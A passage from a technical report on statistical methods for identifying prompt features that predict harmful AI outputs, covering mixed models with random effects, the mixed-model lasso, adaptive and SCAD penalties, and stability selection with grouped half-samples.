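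The analyst can also check what the estimator returns when the true effect is zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes this check for a study that measured models' preferences with five instruments. The researchers simulated data with the same numbers of models and instruments but no instrument effect, and used the resulting estimate as a floor for judging the real one. They matched the number of models because it determines how well the method can separate the sources of variance.

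More data of another kind can't make up for having few groups. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Their reliability measure, the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between models, ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10.

The comparison between older and newer models in Ford, Van Doren and Dix has the same limit. Seventeen annotators rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. If no one rated both groups, an annotator variance of 0.36 would by itself give a standard error of √(0.36/17 + 0.36/12), or about 0.23. The reported standard errors for comparing newer models with GPT-4o are 0.23 to 0.24, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 29 annotators.

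With very few groups, it is often better to give each one its own fixed coefficient and limit the conclusions to those groups. Messing did this for models because researchers choose them deliberately, while Hardy and colleagues treated models as a sample because they wanted to generalise. Keller and colleagues draw a similar distinction for questions, between accuracy on a particular benchmark and accuracy on all questions like those in it. Two models can differ significantly in their accuracy on the benchmark but not in their accuracy on all such questions. For the developer, prompt families are a natural random effect if future users will bring new ones, but the four models are probably better as fixed coefficients.

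### Features that are correlated with the groups

The standard mixed model assumes that the random effects are unrelated to the features, which will often be wrong. For example, users may turn on web search more often for prompt families about weapons or current events, and those families may provoke more harm for reasons nobody measured.

Such a feature can have one association with harm between families and another within them. Between families, the question is whether those that use search more have higher average harm. Within a family, it is whether responses with search are more harmful than responses without it. An ordinary random effect blends the two associations. For a continuous harm score, the weight on the association between families, relative to the weight on the one within, is multiplied by

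(1 − ρ) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

which in the constructed example is 0.8 / 4.8, or one sixth.

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of one and varies as much between families as within them. Its coefficient for predicting the score is zero within families and 0.3 between them. A regression without random effects would average the two coefficients and give 0.15. The mixed model gives the between-family coefficient a weight of one seventh, so its estimate is about 0.043. If the unexplained variance of the score is one, that estimate is still 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the feature would be significant at the 5% level about 64% of the time. With 2,000 families instead of 200, the same estimate would be more than seven standard errors from zero.

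The remedy is to split the feature into its family average x̄_j and each response's difference from that average:

y_ij = β₀ + β_W(x_ij − x̄_j) + β_B x̄_j + b_j + e_ij

The coefficient within families is β_W, and the coefficient between them is β_B. In this example, the estimate of β_W would be close to zero and the estimate of β_B close to 0.3. A developer can use β_B to decide which families to monitor, since it helps predict harm. But β_W is the better guide for deciding whether to change a setting, because stable differences between families can't distort it.

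The split cannot help with a feature that never varies within a group. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Mexican Spanish versions of the Appen prompts, with nine annotators for each language. Each annotator rated only one language, so a difference in harm between the languages could come from the models or from one panel being more lenient. The random effect for annotators widens the interval to allow for chance differences between the panels, but it does not remove a systematic difference in leniency. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds ratio for Spanish against English was 1.06, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.71.

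Comparisons between models are safer in that study because every annotator rated all four. Qwen Omni's odds of a more severe rating were 0.38 times Pixtral Large's in English and 1.29 times in Spanish. A more lenient panel would give both models less severe ratings without changing their order, so the reversal is good evidence that language matters for at least one of them, though a difference in how persuasive the translated prompts were could have contributed.

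Differences within a family can also mislead, because subtracting the family average does not remove the effect of a user's determination if it varies from one request to the next.

Rare harm also limits comparisons of harmful and harmless responses within a family. At a 1% rate, only about 40 responses would be harmful, so at least 160 of the 200 families would have none and would contribute nothing to these comparisons. Splitting every feature that varies within families would also turn the 500 candidates into as many as 1,000, and no more than 40 families would inform the within-family half.

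## Penalised selection in mixed models

Schelldorfer and colleagues added the lasso penalty to the likelihood of a mixed model to get a short list of features. Their method is for continuous outcomes such as a harm score, and yes-or-no labels need a further approximation.

### The penalised likelihood

The method chooses the coefficients and variances that minimise

½ log|V| + ½ (y − Xβ)ᵀV⁻¹(y − Xβ) + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₅₀₀|)

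Here y is the list of 4,000 harm scores, Xβ is the list of predictions from the features, and V is a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix of variances and covariances. With one random effect for the prompt family, V has σ_b² + σ_e² on its diagonal, σ_b² wherever two different responses share a family, and zero elsewhere. The middle term measures the prediction errors, and gives less weight to an error shared by a whole family than to errors specific to single responses. The first term, half the logarithm of V's determinant, grows with the variances. Without it, larger variances would always improve the fit. The penalty applies only to the fixed effects.

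If the developer knew the two variances, this would be an ordinary lasso on adjusted data. The adjustment subtracts a fraction of each family's average from every score and every feature, and the fraction is

1 − √[(1 − ρ) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

With 20 responses per family and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the mixed model subtracts a fraction 1 − √(0.8 / 4.8), or 0.59, of each family's average. An analysis that ignored the families would subtract none of it, and one that only compared responses within families would subtract all of it.

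The variances are unknown, though, and estimating them makes the problem harder. The ordinary lasso's objective is convex, meaning it never curves downward, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum. The mixed-model objective is convex in the coefficients when the variances are fixed, but not in the coefficients and variances together. For a single response with prediction error r and variance v, the first two terms are ½ log v + r²/(2v). Their sum curves upward in v when v is below 2r² and downward when v is above it. An algorithm can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the overall minimum.

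Schelldorfer and colleagues use coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. For each coefficient, the algorithm approximates the negative log-likelihood by a quadratic curve, adds the penalty, and moves towards the minimum of the sum. It shortens the step if necessary so that the true objective falls. Because the penalty has a sharp corner at zero, the best value for many coefficients is exactly zero. The algorithm then updates the variance parameters in the same way and repeats the cycle until the changes are negligible.

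They proved that this procedure converges to a stationary point, but not that the point is the global minimum. Rohart, San-Cristobal and Laurent (2012), in *Fixed effects Selection in high dimensional Linear Mixed Models*, ran a different algorithm for nearly the same objective from many starting values. On simulated data with 600 features, it always reached the same answer. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one simulated design.

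### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The developer fits the model for a range of values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + log(N) × (nonzero coefficients + variance parameters)

With N = 4,000 responses, each extra feature adds log(N), or about 8.3, so it must improve the first term by more than that. For an uncorrelated feature whose coefficient is not shrunk, this is like requiring a p-value below about 0.004, and about two of the 490 irrelevant features would pass. The lasso's shrinkage changes these numbers. But log(N) does not depend on the number of candidates, so with 5,000 candidates about 20 would pass.

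BIC can also break down when there are more candidates than observations. As λ falls, enough features enter to fit the data perfectly, the estimated error variance drops to zero, and the likelihood goes to infinity. In most of their simulated datasets with 120 observations and 600 features, Rohart and colleagues found that the number of features selected by the lasso jumped from fewer than 15 to more than 120 at a certain value of λ. They recommend searching only values of λ above that point. They also considered the extended BIC, a stricter criterion that, unlike BIC, accounts for the number of candidates, but judged it usually too conservative. With 4,000 responses, this problem does not arise for the developer's 500 features, but it could for an autoencoder with 4,096.

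Schelldorfer and colleagues chose BIC because it worked best in their experiments, not for a theoretical reason. The main alternative is cross-validation, which picks the λ whose model best predicts held-out data. Peter and Breheny (2025), in *Cross-Validation in Penalized Linear Mixed Models*, argue that researchers have wrongly assumed that procedures designed for independent data also work for mixed models, and they offer a corrected version.

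### Screening and exact selection

A selection method has the screening property if the probability that it selects every relevant feature approaches one as the data grow. Exact selection is a stronger property that also requires the method to select no irrelevant features. Schelldorfer and colleagues proved screening for their mixed-model lasso, but not exact selection.

Both properties require the relevant coefficients to be large enough, but they differ in how much correlation between features they allow. Screening needs a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, a combination of features with most of its weight on the relevant ones must not cancel out to give predictions close to zero. Two almost identical relevant features would violate this condition.

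The lasso needs the more demanding irrepresentable condition to select exactly the relevant features. Suppose two relevant features are uncorrelated with each other and both increase harm, while an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each. All three have a standard deviation of one. The lasso shrinks both relevant coefficients, which leaves part of their effects in the prediction errors. At the lasso's solution, the covariance between each selected feature and the errors is λ in size, and no omitted feature can have a covariance larger than λ. If the lasso omitted the irrelevant feature, its covariance with the errors would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, so the lasso has to include it.

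More data would allow a smaller λ, but the ratio would still be 1.2 and the false discovery would remain. If one of the relevant features reduced harm, the two contributions would cancel and the irrelevant feature could be left out of the model. The irrepresentable condition requires this ratio to be below one for every irrelevant feature. Schelldorfer and colleagues expect many datasets to violate this condition, and a few hundred overlapping measurements of prompts would probably violate it too.

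The minimum effect size is a problem even for screening. In the mixed-model theorem it is proportional to

s × log²(N) × √(log(p) / N)

where s is the number of relevant features, p is the number of candidates and N is now the number of groups, assuming p is larger than N. With ten relevant features, 500 candidates and 200 families, this comes to about 50 if the unknown constants are set to one. The developer's relevant coefficients are 0.20. Schelldorfer and colleagues themselves call the condition "clearly very restrictive" and say that it could be refined, so the method may work well where the theorem does not apply. Still, the theorem gives the developer no assurance, and it depends on the number of families, not the number of responses.

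Even perfect screening would not limit false discoveries. A procedure that always selected all 500 features would never miss a relevant one, but 98% of its selections would be false. The ordinary lasso selects no more features than there are observations, which restricts the number of selections with 4,000 features and 100 observations, but not with 500 features and 4,000 observations. Schelldorfer and colleagues see screening as a first stage, after which subsampling or p-values can remove false selections.

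### Simulated data

Schelldorfer and colleagues tested their method on four simulated designs, with 100 datasets for each. The observations came in groups of six, the true error variance was 0.25, and there were five true terms, including the intercept. Both the mixed-model lasso and the ordinary lasso kept all five terms in every dataset. The table gives averages.

| Observations | Candidates | False selections, mixed model | False selections, ordinary lasso | Error variance, mixed model | Error variance, ordinary lasso |
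|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 300 | 1.70 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| 180 | 500 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 1.94 |
| 150 | 300 (one random effect too many) | 0.56 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 7.85 |

Excluding the intercept, about 30% of the features the mixed model selected in the first design were false. The ordinary lasso did about as well in the first three designs. Its average number of false selections in the fourth comes mostly from a few datasets with very many, since the standard deviation was about 12.

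The mixed model's clearer gain is in estimating the error variance, because the ordinary lasso has no term for differences between groups and treats them as noise. In a separate simulation with 500 candidates and equal random-effect and error variances, the mixed model also predicted new observations from the same groups better, with a mean squared prediction error of 2.00, against 4.35 for the ordinary lasso. That advantage would not extend to prompt families the developer has never seen, because their random effects would be unknown.

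Ignoring the groups probably did so little damage to the selected set because the simulated features varied freely within groups. As the design effects showed, ignoring families does the most damage among features that are constant within a family, and these simulations had none apart from the intercept. *Penalized mixed models to adjust for batch effects and unobserved confounding* (2025) warns that the ordinary lasso can select spurious features when there are unmeasured confounders. The mixed model's advantage could therefore be larger on the developer's data than in the table, but this evidence cannot show how much larger.

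The method kept every true term, but this is less impressive than it looks. Between one and four of the five terms were exempt from the penalty, so the method kept them automatically. The others had coefficients at least 40 standard errors from zero, whereas those of the developer's relevant features are two standard errors from zero.

Rohart and colleagues tested a harder problem, with 120 observations and coefficients roughly six standard errors from zero. With 600 candidates, the ordinary lasso found 2.06 of the five true terms on average, while the mixed-model lasso found 4.99. The mixed-model lasso did not penalise two of the five, but it also found nearly all of the other three. This is the best evidence here that including random effects improves power.

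The mixed-model lasso also averaged 2.2 false selections in that design. It selected exactly the right set in only 25% of the datasets, and in 17% and 39% in two other designs. When Rohart and colleagues replaced the lasso step with a sequence of hypothesis tests, they recovered the right set in 80–95% of datasets. The data must therefore have contained enough information to identify the right set, but the lasso failed to use it.

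The number of false selections also seems to depend on the implementation. Ghosh and Thoresen (2016), in *Non-Concave Penalization in Linear Mixed-Effects Models and Regularized Selection of Fixed Effects*, used almost the same design as the first row of the table, but with 300 to 500 candidates their version of the mixed-model lasso made 4.4 to 6.2 false selections instead of 1.7. The correlation between neighbouring features is unlikely to explain the gap, because Schelldorfer and colleagues used 0.2, which lies between the values of 0 and 0.5 that Ghosh and Thoresen used. Different starting values or a different grid for λ might explain it.

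### Real data

Schelldorfer and colleagues also applied the method to the production of riboflavin (vitamin B2) by the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. They had expression levels for 4,088 genes but only 111 observations, in 28 groups. The mixed-model lasso selected 18 genes and the ordinary lasso 21. The estimated error variance was 0.18 with the mixed-model lasso, down from 0.30 with the ordinary lasso, and differences between groups accounted for 53% of the total variability.

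All versions of the lasso ranked the same gene first, but they agreed less on lower-ranked genes. The mixed-model lasso's fourth gene ranked 13th in its adaptive version, and the ordinary lasso did not select it. Nobody knows which genes are relevant, so a shorter list is not evidence of fewer false discoveries. Rohart and colleagues had a similar result with 375 metabolic measurements from 506 pigs, where adding random effects for batch and family reduced the number selected from 14 to 11. They left open whether the 11 were more relevant.

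The riboflavin analysis also used the data to decide which genes should have random slopes. Schelldorfer and colleagues first ran an ordinary lasso, then tried a random slope for each selected gene, and ended up with two random slopes. Ordinary p-values would not account for this extra round of selection.

### Features whose effects differ between groups

Random slopes interfere with the penalty because the lasso penalises a feature's average coefficient but not each group's deviation from it. If the penalty shrinks the average to zero, the deviations can absorb the whole effect. In simulations, Schelldorfer and colleagues found that the estimated average went to zero, the estimated variance of the deviations grew, and the predicted deviations centred on the true effect instead of zero.

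In Van Doren and Ford's study, for example, the four models' coefficients for text-only attacks ranged from −1.00 to 2.39, with an average of 0.68. If these values were exact, their variance around the average would be 1.56. Setting the average to zero would raise the estimated variance to 2.02 and increase −2 × log-likelihood by 4 × log(2.02 / 1.56), or about 1.0. Dropping the coefficient would lower BIC by 8.3, so the analysis would leave text-only attacks out of the selected set, even though they have a large effect on at least two of the models.

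Schelldorfer and colleagues advise exempting any feature with a random slope from the penalty. An exempt feature is always selected, so its selection is no evidence that it predicts harmful outputs, and the developer has to test it separately. The developer also has to specify in advance which effects vary, even though the analysis may be intended partly to find that out.

With only four models, it may be better to drop the random slopes and give each feature a separate coefficient for each model. That makes 2,000 coefficients, all of which can be penalised. Each would depend on about a quarter of the responses, so its standard error would roughly double. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.8 in one model and zero in the other three. Its average is 0.2, and the separate coefficient would be twice as many standard errors from zero as the average. For a feature with the same effect in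 every model, each separate coefficient would be half as many standard errors from zero as the average. The choice depends on whether the developer most wants to find features that affect one model or features that affect all of them.

*Scalable Subset Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (Thompson, Wand and Wang, 2025) selects fixed effects and random slopes together. It penalises the number of nonzero coefficients and nonzero slope variances rather than the size of the coefficients, so it does not shrink whatever stays in the model. A feature can have a random slope only if it also has a fixed effect. A feature that increases harm in some AI models and reduces it equally in others can still be selected, because its average coefficient only has to differ slightly from zero, but it incurs both penalties.

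Their method handles around 10,000 candidates, while most earlier methods for joint selection had been tried on tens or hundreds. To reach that scale, they assume that the random effects of different features are uncorrelated. They also prove a bound on how far the fitted model is from the true distribution of the data, but this does not bound false discoveries.

### Penalties that shrink large effects less

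The lasso's shrinkage can be severe. In Rohart and colleagues' simulation with 600 candidates, the three penalised coefficients each had a true value of 0.67, but their average estimates were between 0.31 and 0.38. Refitting an ordinary mixed model with only the selected features raised the averages to 0.61–0.63. But refitting does not change which features are selected, and the same shrinkage caused the lasso to select the irrelevant feature in the earlier example.

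The adaptive lasso runs the lasso twice. In the second run, each feature's penalty is λ|β| divided by the size of its first estimate, so a feature first estimated at 0.40 gets a weight of 2.5 and one at 0.05 gets a weight of 20. Features dropped in the first run cannot return, so the second run never selects more features than the first. In ordinary regression, the adaptive lasso can achieve exact selection under the condition that the lasso needs for screening, which is weaker than the condition the lasso needs for exact selection.

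In Schelldorfer and colleagues' simulations, the adaptive lasso removed most of the bias but at most 0.12 false selections per dataset on average. On the riboflavin data, it reduced the number of selected genes from 18 to 14. Results can be much worse with poor weights. Rohart and colleagues calculated the weights from regressions on one feature at a time, and with 600 candidate features they recovered the exact set of relevant features in 1% of datasets, compared with 25% for the plain lasso. *Adaptive LASSO Penalized Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation through Least Squares Approximation* (2026) combines the adaptive penalty with a measure of fit that is less sensitive to outliers.

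The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty, or SCAD, penalises small coefficients as the lasso does but is constant for large ones. With λ = 0.1, the usual settings and a single standardised feature, both penalties shrink an estimate of 0.15 to 0.05. The lasso shrinks an estimate of 0.40 to 0.30, while SCAD keeps it at 0.40. If the relevant coefficients are large, SCAD therefore leaves none of their effect in the errors, so a correlated but irrelevant feature isn't selected to explain it.

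Fan and Li (2012), in *Variable Selection in Linear Mixed Effects Models*, proved that penalties of this kind can select exactly the right fixed effects under weaker limits on correlation. They showed that a local minimum with this property exists, but not that it is the overall minimum. To simplify the computation, they replaced the random-effect variances with a fixed guess instead of estimating them. Ghosh and Thoresen object that this guess is hard to choose, and estimate the variances along with the coefficients.

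In Ghosh and Thoresen's simulations, SCAD made 2.2 to 3.3 false selections and the lasso made 4.4 to 6.2, while both kept every true term. The true coefficients were again very large. If they were only two standard errors from zero, a λ large enough to exclude most irrelevant features would also shrink the relevant ones, so SCAD would behave much more like the lasso.

### Crossed groups and yes-or-no labels

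The original software, an R package called lmmlasso, allows only one kind of group, which is a serious limit for a developer who has both prompt families and judges. Rohart and colleagues' method, in the R package MMS, allows several. It treats the random effects as missing data and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each group's deviation, using the current coefficients and variances.
2. Subtract the deviations from the scores and run an ordinary lasso on what is left.
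3. Re-estimate the deviations with the new coefficients.
4. Update the variances, and drop any kind of group whose variance is almost zero.

This is a version of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. In one comparison it was about 30 times faster than lmmlasso, because it never inverts the large matrix V. Any selection method for ordinary regression can replace the lasso in the second step, although the algorithm may then not be guaranteed to converge.

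Oliveira, Schumacher and Lachos (2023) follow the same approach using glmnet, a fast and widely used lasso package, in *The Use of the EM Algorithm for Regularization Problems*. They report better results than the older package glmmLasso in every scenario they tried, but they tested only continuous outcomes, and glmmLasso also accepts yes-or-no labels. *Estimation and variable selection in high dimension in nonlinear mixed-effects models* (2025) extends the penalised likelihood to models in which the outcome is not a weighted sum of the features.

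Yes-or-no labels are harder because the likelihood has no exact formula. The probability of a family's 20 labels depends on its unknown random effect, so it has to be averaged over every value the effect could take. A common shortcut, penalised quasi-likelihood, converts the labels into approximate continuous scores, fits a linear mixed model to them, recalculates the scores from the fit and repeats. *Penalized generalized linear mixed models for longitudinal outcomes in genetic association studies* (2025) adds a lasso penalty to this procedure for studies with more genetic variants than observations, and Thompson and colleagues use the same approximation.

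The shortcut works best when each group contains a lot of information. At a 1% rate of harm, the developer's families average 0.2 harmful responses each, so the approximation could be poor. The theory is also less developed. Ghosh and Thoresen argue that their general results cover logistic mixed models, but they leave an efficient algorithm for later work.

Few methods are available at this scale. Thompson and colleagues compare 16, including their own. Eight handle outcomes such as yes-or-no labels, and only two of those have published experiments with around a thousand or more candidate features. Before relying on either, the developer could test it by keeping the real features and families and simulating harm labels from ten chosen features, with harm occurring at a realistic rate. The developer would then count how many of the ten the software finds and how many other features it selects.

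## Stability selection and its error bound

The mixed-model lasso gives the developer a short list of features, but no limit on how many of its entries are false. Stability selection adds one by running a selector on many random halves of the data and keeping the features it repeatedly selects. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, designed it to be combined with existing methods, so the selector can be either the ordinary lasso or the mixed-model lasso.

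### The procedure

The developer chooses a number of features q and a threshold π, then follows five steps:

1. Draw half of the observations at random.
2. Run the selector on that half. With the lasso, this means lowering λ until q features have entered the model.
3. Repeat the first two steps, usually about 100 times.
4. Calculate each feature's selection frequency, the share of runs that selected it.
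5. Keep the features whose selection frequency is at least π.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. They tested stability selection on the riboflavin data by shuffling the values of all but six of the 4,088 genes, so that the shuffled genes had no real association with the outcome. A lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled.

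Fixing q also means that the developer doesn't need BIC to choose the penalty. *SEMMS with Random Effects* (2026) tests the package glmmLasso on one simulated dataset with 50 candidate features, two of them relevant. The package selected nothing, perhaps because it used BIC to choose the penalty. A plain lasso that ignored the groups selected both relevant features and 17 irrelevant ones.

### The bound

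Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / [(2π − 1)p]

where p is the number of candidates and q is the average number of features selected per half-sample. With 500 candidates, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400 / (0.8 × 500), or exactly one false selection.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when each run splits the data in two and uses both halves. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 20 / 500 = 4% chance of being selected in any half-sample. If the two halves are independent, both select it in 0.04² = 0.16% of splits on average. A feature with a selection frequency of at least 0.9 is missing from at most 10% of the half-samples, so both halves must select it in at least 80% of the splits. The probability that a share averaging 0.16% reaches 80% is at most 0.16% / 80% = 0.2%, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.16%. Across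 500 features, the expected number of false selections is therefore at most 500 × 0.002 = 1.

The proof needs two assumptions to cap an irrelevant feature's chance at 4%. The selector must do no worse than random guessing, which is a mild assumption. The irrelevant features must also be exchangeable, which in practice means that the selector is equally likely to pick any of them. This assumption is more demanding. Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, point out that even a small change to a correlation matrix that satisfies it would violate it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann accept that real data may not satisfy it, though the bound held up well in their experiments.

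The bound grows with the square of q, so selecting 40 features per half-sample instead of 20 raises it from 1 to 4. With q still at 20 but 100 candidates instead of 500, the bound would be 5. Adding candidates lowers the bound, which can be misleading. If the developer added 3,500 autoencoder features that are never active in the data, the selected set would stay the same but the bound would fall from 1 to 0.125. Features that the selector can never pick are not exchangeable with the others, and the developer should remove them before counting p.

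The bound limits the expected number of false selections, which statisticians call the per-family error rate. One expected false selection matters much more in a list of two features than in a list of 20. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2014) explains that the family-wise error rate never exceeds the per-family error rate. A bound of 0.05 on the expected count therefore limits the family-wise error rate, and with it the false discovery rate, to 5%. A bound of 1 places no limit on either rate, because neither can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 at the same threshold would require a q of about 4.5. No more than about five features could then reach a selection frequency of 0.9, even though ten are relevant. Other methods, such as the one proposed in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (Sun, Cai and Zhong,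 2025), combine repeated runs while controlling the false discovery rate itself.

### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, always use both halves of each split and recommend 50 splits. Their version requires neither exchangeability nor a selector that beats guessing, but it redefines an error as a selected feature that the selector would pick in at most a share θ of half-samples. θ is usually q / p, which is 4% in the example.

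If both of the original assumptions hold, every irrelevant feature falls into this category and the bound is the same as before. If they don't hold, irrelevant features that the lasso selects often are not counted as errors. One example is the irrelevant feature in the previous section that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two relevant features. With enough data, the lasso selects it in nearly every half-sample, so it passes any threshold. Medical vocabulary would pass too if the judge wrongly flags medical responses. Shah and Samworth argue that stability selection can only be expected to favour the features that its selector tends to choose, and Hofner and colleagues add that a feature selected this often is hard to regard as noise. But by this report's definition the correlated feature is still a false discovery, and the developer could waste an experiment on it.

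Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso can help with such a feature. In each run, it gives every feature a randomly increased penalty. Suppose each penalty is equally likely to be λ or 2λ. The lasso excludes the irrelevant feature when that feature's penalty is at least 0.6 times the sum of the other two features' penalties. This happens in three of the eight combinations, so with plenty of data the irrelevant feature's selection frequency would fall from nearly 100% to about 63%. That is below a threshold of 0.9 but above some of the lower thresholds in the table below. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) also tries to exclude correlated irrelevant features, but by adding random noise to the feature values.

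Shah and Samworth also derive two tighter bounds. The original argument allows for a worst case in which the share of splits where both halves select a feature is either zero or exactly 2π − 1. In their simulations, the distribution of this share looked nothing like that. One of the tighter bounds assumes the distribution has a single peak, and the other assumes r-concavity, a stronger condition that also limits how slowly the tail decays.

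The table applies the three bounds to the constructed example, with 50 splits. The last two columns are rough calculations for independent features, with each of the ten relevant coefficients two standard errors from zero in the full data.

| Assumption about the distribution | Bound at π = 0.90 | Lowest π with a bound of one | False selections at that π | Relevant features found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
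| None | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Single peak | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| r-concave | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The original bound is extremely conservative here. When it is set to allow one false selection, the procedure makes only about 0.01 on average. It also finds almost no relevant features, fewer than the average of 0.3 that the Bonferroni correction finds. The r-concave bound is much closer to the actual error.

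Even in the best row, stability selection finds only about one relevant feature in ten. A coefficient that is two standard errors from zero on the full data is only 1.4 standard errors from zero on half of it, and the selector picks it about a quarter of the time. Repeating the selection adds no information to the data. In this simple case, selection frequency rises steadily with the size of the full-data estimate, so stability selection ranks the features in the same order as an ordinary test.

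Shah and Samworth's simulations support this. A lasso with the ideal penalty did about as well as stability selection with the ideal threshold. The advantage of stability selection is that its bound gives the analyst a way to choose the threshold, whereas nobody knows the ideal penalty.

### Simulations and newer bounds

Hofner and colleagues tested all three bounds on simulated yes-or-no outcomes, with 50 to 500 observations and 100 to 1,000 candidate features, of which two to eight were relevant. They selected features with boosting, which builds a regression by repeatedly making a small update to the coefficient of the feature that best explains the remaining error.

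The average number of false selections exceeded the single-peak bound in 1.2% of the settings and the r-concave bound in 4.0%. Power increased with the stronger assumptions and with more observations. It was lower when the features were correlated, and very low with 50 observations, where each half-sample had 25. In the version published in 2015, Hofner and colleagues conclude that the original method is quite conservative and that using complementary pairs is much less conservative.

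These results are encouraging, but the relevant coefficients were 1 or −1, five times as large as the developer's 0.20, and the observations were independent.

Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, recover more of the lost power by averaging a function of each feature's selection frequency over a range of penalties. The original method uses only the highest frequency in that range. In one version of their method, the function is (2 × frequency − 1)³, with frequencies below one half counted as zero. This allows a much tighter bound. In the constructed example, with only one penalty value, a feature would need a frequency of about 0.54 instead of 0.90. By the same rough calculation as in the table, the expected number of false selections would be close to one, nearly equal to the bound.

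Melikechi and Miller ran each method on a simulated dataset with 200 candidates, 15 of them relevant, and set a limit of one expected false selection. The original method found two relevant features and the r-concave version found three. The cubic version of the new method found eight, with one false selection. On a colon cancer dataset with 1,908 genes, the original method selected 1 gene, the r-concave version 7 and the cubic version 16. Nobody knows which of those genes are relevant, although Melikechi and Miller found published links to colon cancer for all 16.

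The tighter bound needs a stronger assumption, which is roughly that an irrelevant feature is no more likely to be selected in both halves of several splits than if all those half-samples were independent. Different splits of the same data overlap, so an irrelevant feature selected by chance in one split tends to be selected in others. The assumption can still hold if irrelevant features have a clearly below-average chance of selection. Melikechi and Miller examined the assumption in simulations. They also estimate the false discovery rate by dividing the bound by the number of features selected, an approximation meant for large numbers of candidates.

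*Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) adapts the method by choosing π from the data and then calculating the q that gives the desired bound. In hard problems, according to the paper, even relevant features may have selection frequencies below 0.5, where the original bound does not apply. The developer's relevant features are in this range, at about a quarter. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) bounds the number of false selections when the outcome is itself an estimate of how much a treatment would change each individual's result.

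### Why whole groups must stay together

All of these bounds assume that the two halves are independent. If the developer splits the 4,000 responses at random, about ten responses from each prompt family go into each half. A family that provokes harm for unmeasured reasons does so in both halves. A feature that happens to be common in such families then wrongly looks important in both, so the second half is not an independent check on the first.

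The effect can be large. For irrelevant features that are constant within families, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the estimates from the two halves have a correlation of about 0.71. Such a feature, if selected in one half, is also selected in the other about a third of the time, rather than 4% of the time. The next table shows the approximate number of false selections among 490 such features, still with q = 20.

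| What the developer splits | π = 0.90 | π = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole families | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Single responses | 3 | 10 |
| Bound (no shape assumption at 0.90, r-concave at 0.58) | 1 | 1 |

Adding a random effect to the selector does not fix this, because the same families still appear in both halves. The developer has to draw 100 of the 200 families and put all their responses in the same half. The original proof then applies with families as the observations, provided the families are drawn independently from one population.

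The R package described in *penalizedclr* (2024) already does something similar for matched pairs, such as a patient and a comparable healthy person. It draws half of the pairs and keeps the two members of each pair together.

Crossed groups are harder to keep in separate halves. If the same four AI models answer every prompt, both halves contain all four, even when the developer splits by family. Any error bound then applies only to those four models. Likewise, if a single judge scores every output, the bound applies only to that judge's scores.

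Rare harm also causes a practical difficulty, because with 40 harmful responses in total, some half-samples could contain very few. Shah and Samworth dealt with a similar problem in the colon cancer data by keeping the proportion of cancerous samples the same in every half-sample. The developer could likewise divide the families with at least one harmful response evenly between the halves.

Researchers have occasionally combined stability selection with random effects. Hofner and colleagues used both to compare cells from 17 people with autism and 18 without, with 13,439 measurements and random effects for each person. Four amino acids were selected in every run and a fifth in 97% of them. A bound would apply to people outside the study only if the half-samples consisted of people rather than measurements. The original bound can also be useless when there are few candidates. With the study's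 57 candidate terms and q = 10, the bound is 1.75 even at a threshold of 1, so no threshold could have met the target of one expected false selection without a shape assumption.

In genetics, *LMM-Lasso* (Rakitsch, Lippert and colleagues, 2012) combines the lasso with a random effect for relatedness between individuals, and suggests stability selection as one way to choose the penalty. The method estimates the ratio of the variances once, before adding any features, and then runs an ordinary lasso on transformed data. With 1,196 plants and 213,624 genetic variants, this took 146 minutes, compared with 145 for the plain lasso, so the random effect adds little time to each run. But when every plant is related to the others to some degree, the plants can't be cleanly split into independent halves. Prompt families are easier to split this way, unless they share text or authors.

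### Correlated features split the vote

Stability selection can miss an important predictor when several features are near-duplicates. Suppose five autoencoder features respond to requests for weapons instructions, and the lasso picks one of them almost at random in each half-sample. Each feature would have a selection frequency of about 20%, so none would pass the threshold, even though the lasso selected a feature for these requests every time.

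Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens in a simple case with two close copies of an unmeasured cause. They also simulated data with ten noisy copies of one strong cause, ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. Any of the copies would have been the best single feature for prediction, but many of the weaker features had higher selection frequencies. For most list sizes, stability selection also predicted new data worse than the lasso alone.

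Faletto and Bien address this by grouping similar features into clusters and recording how often the selector picks at least one member of each cluster. In the weapons example, the cluster's frequency would be close to 100%. The analyst can then represent a selected cluster by a weighted average of its members, with more weight on those selected more often. Faletto and Bien also proved cluster versions of the earlier error bounds for single features.

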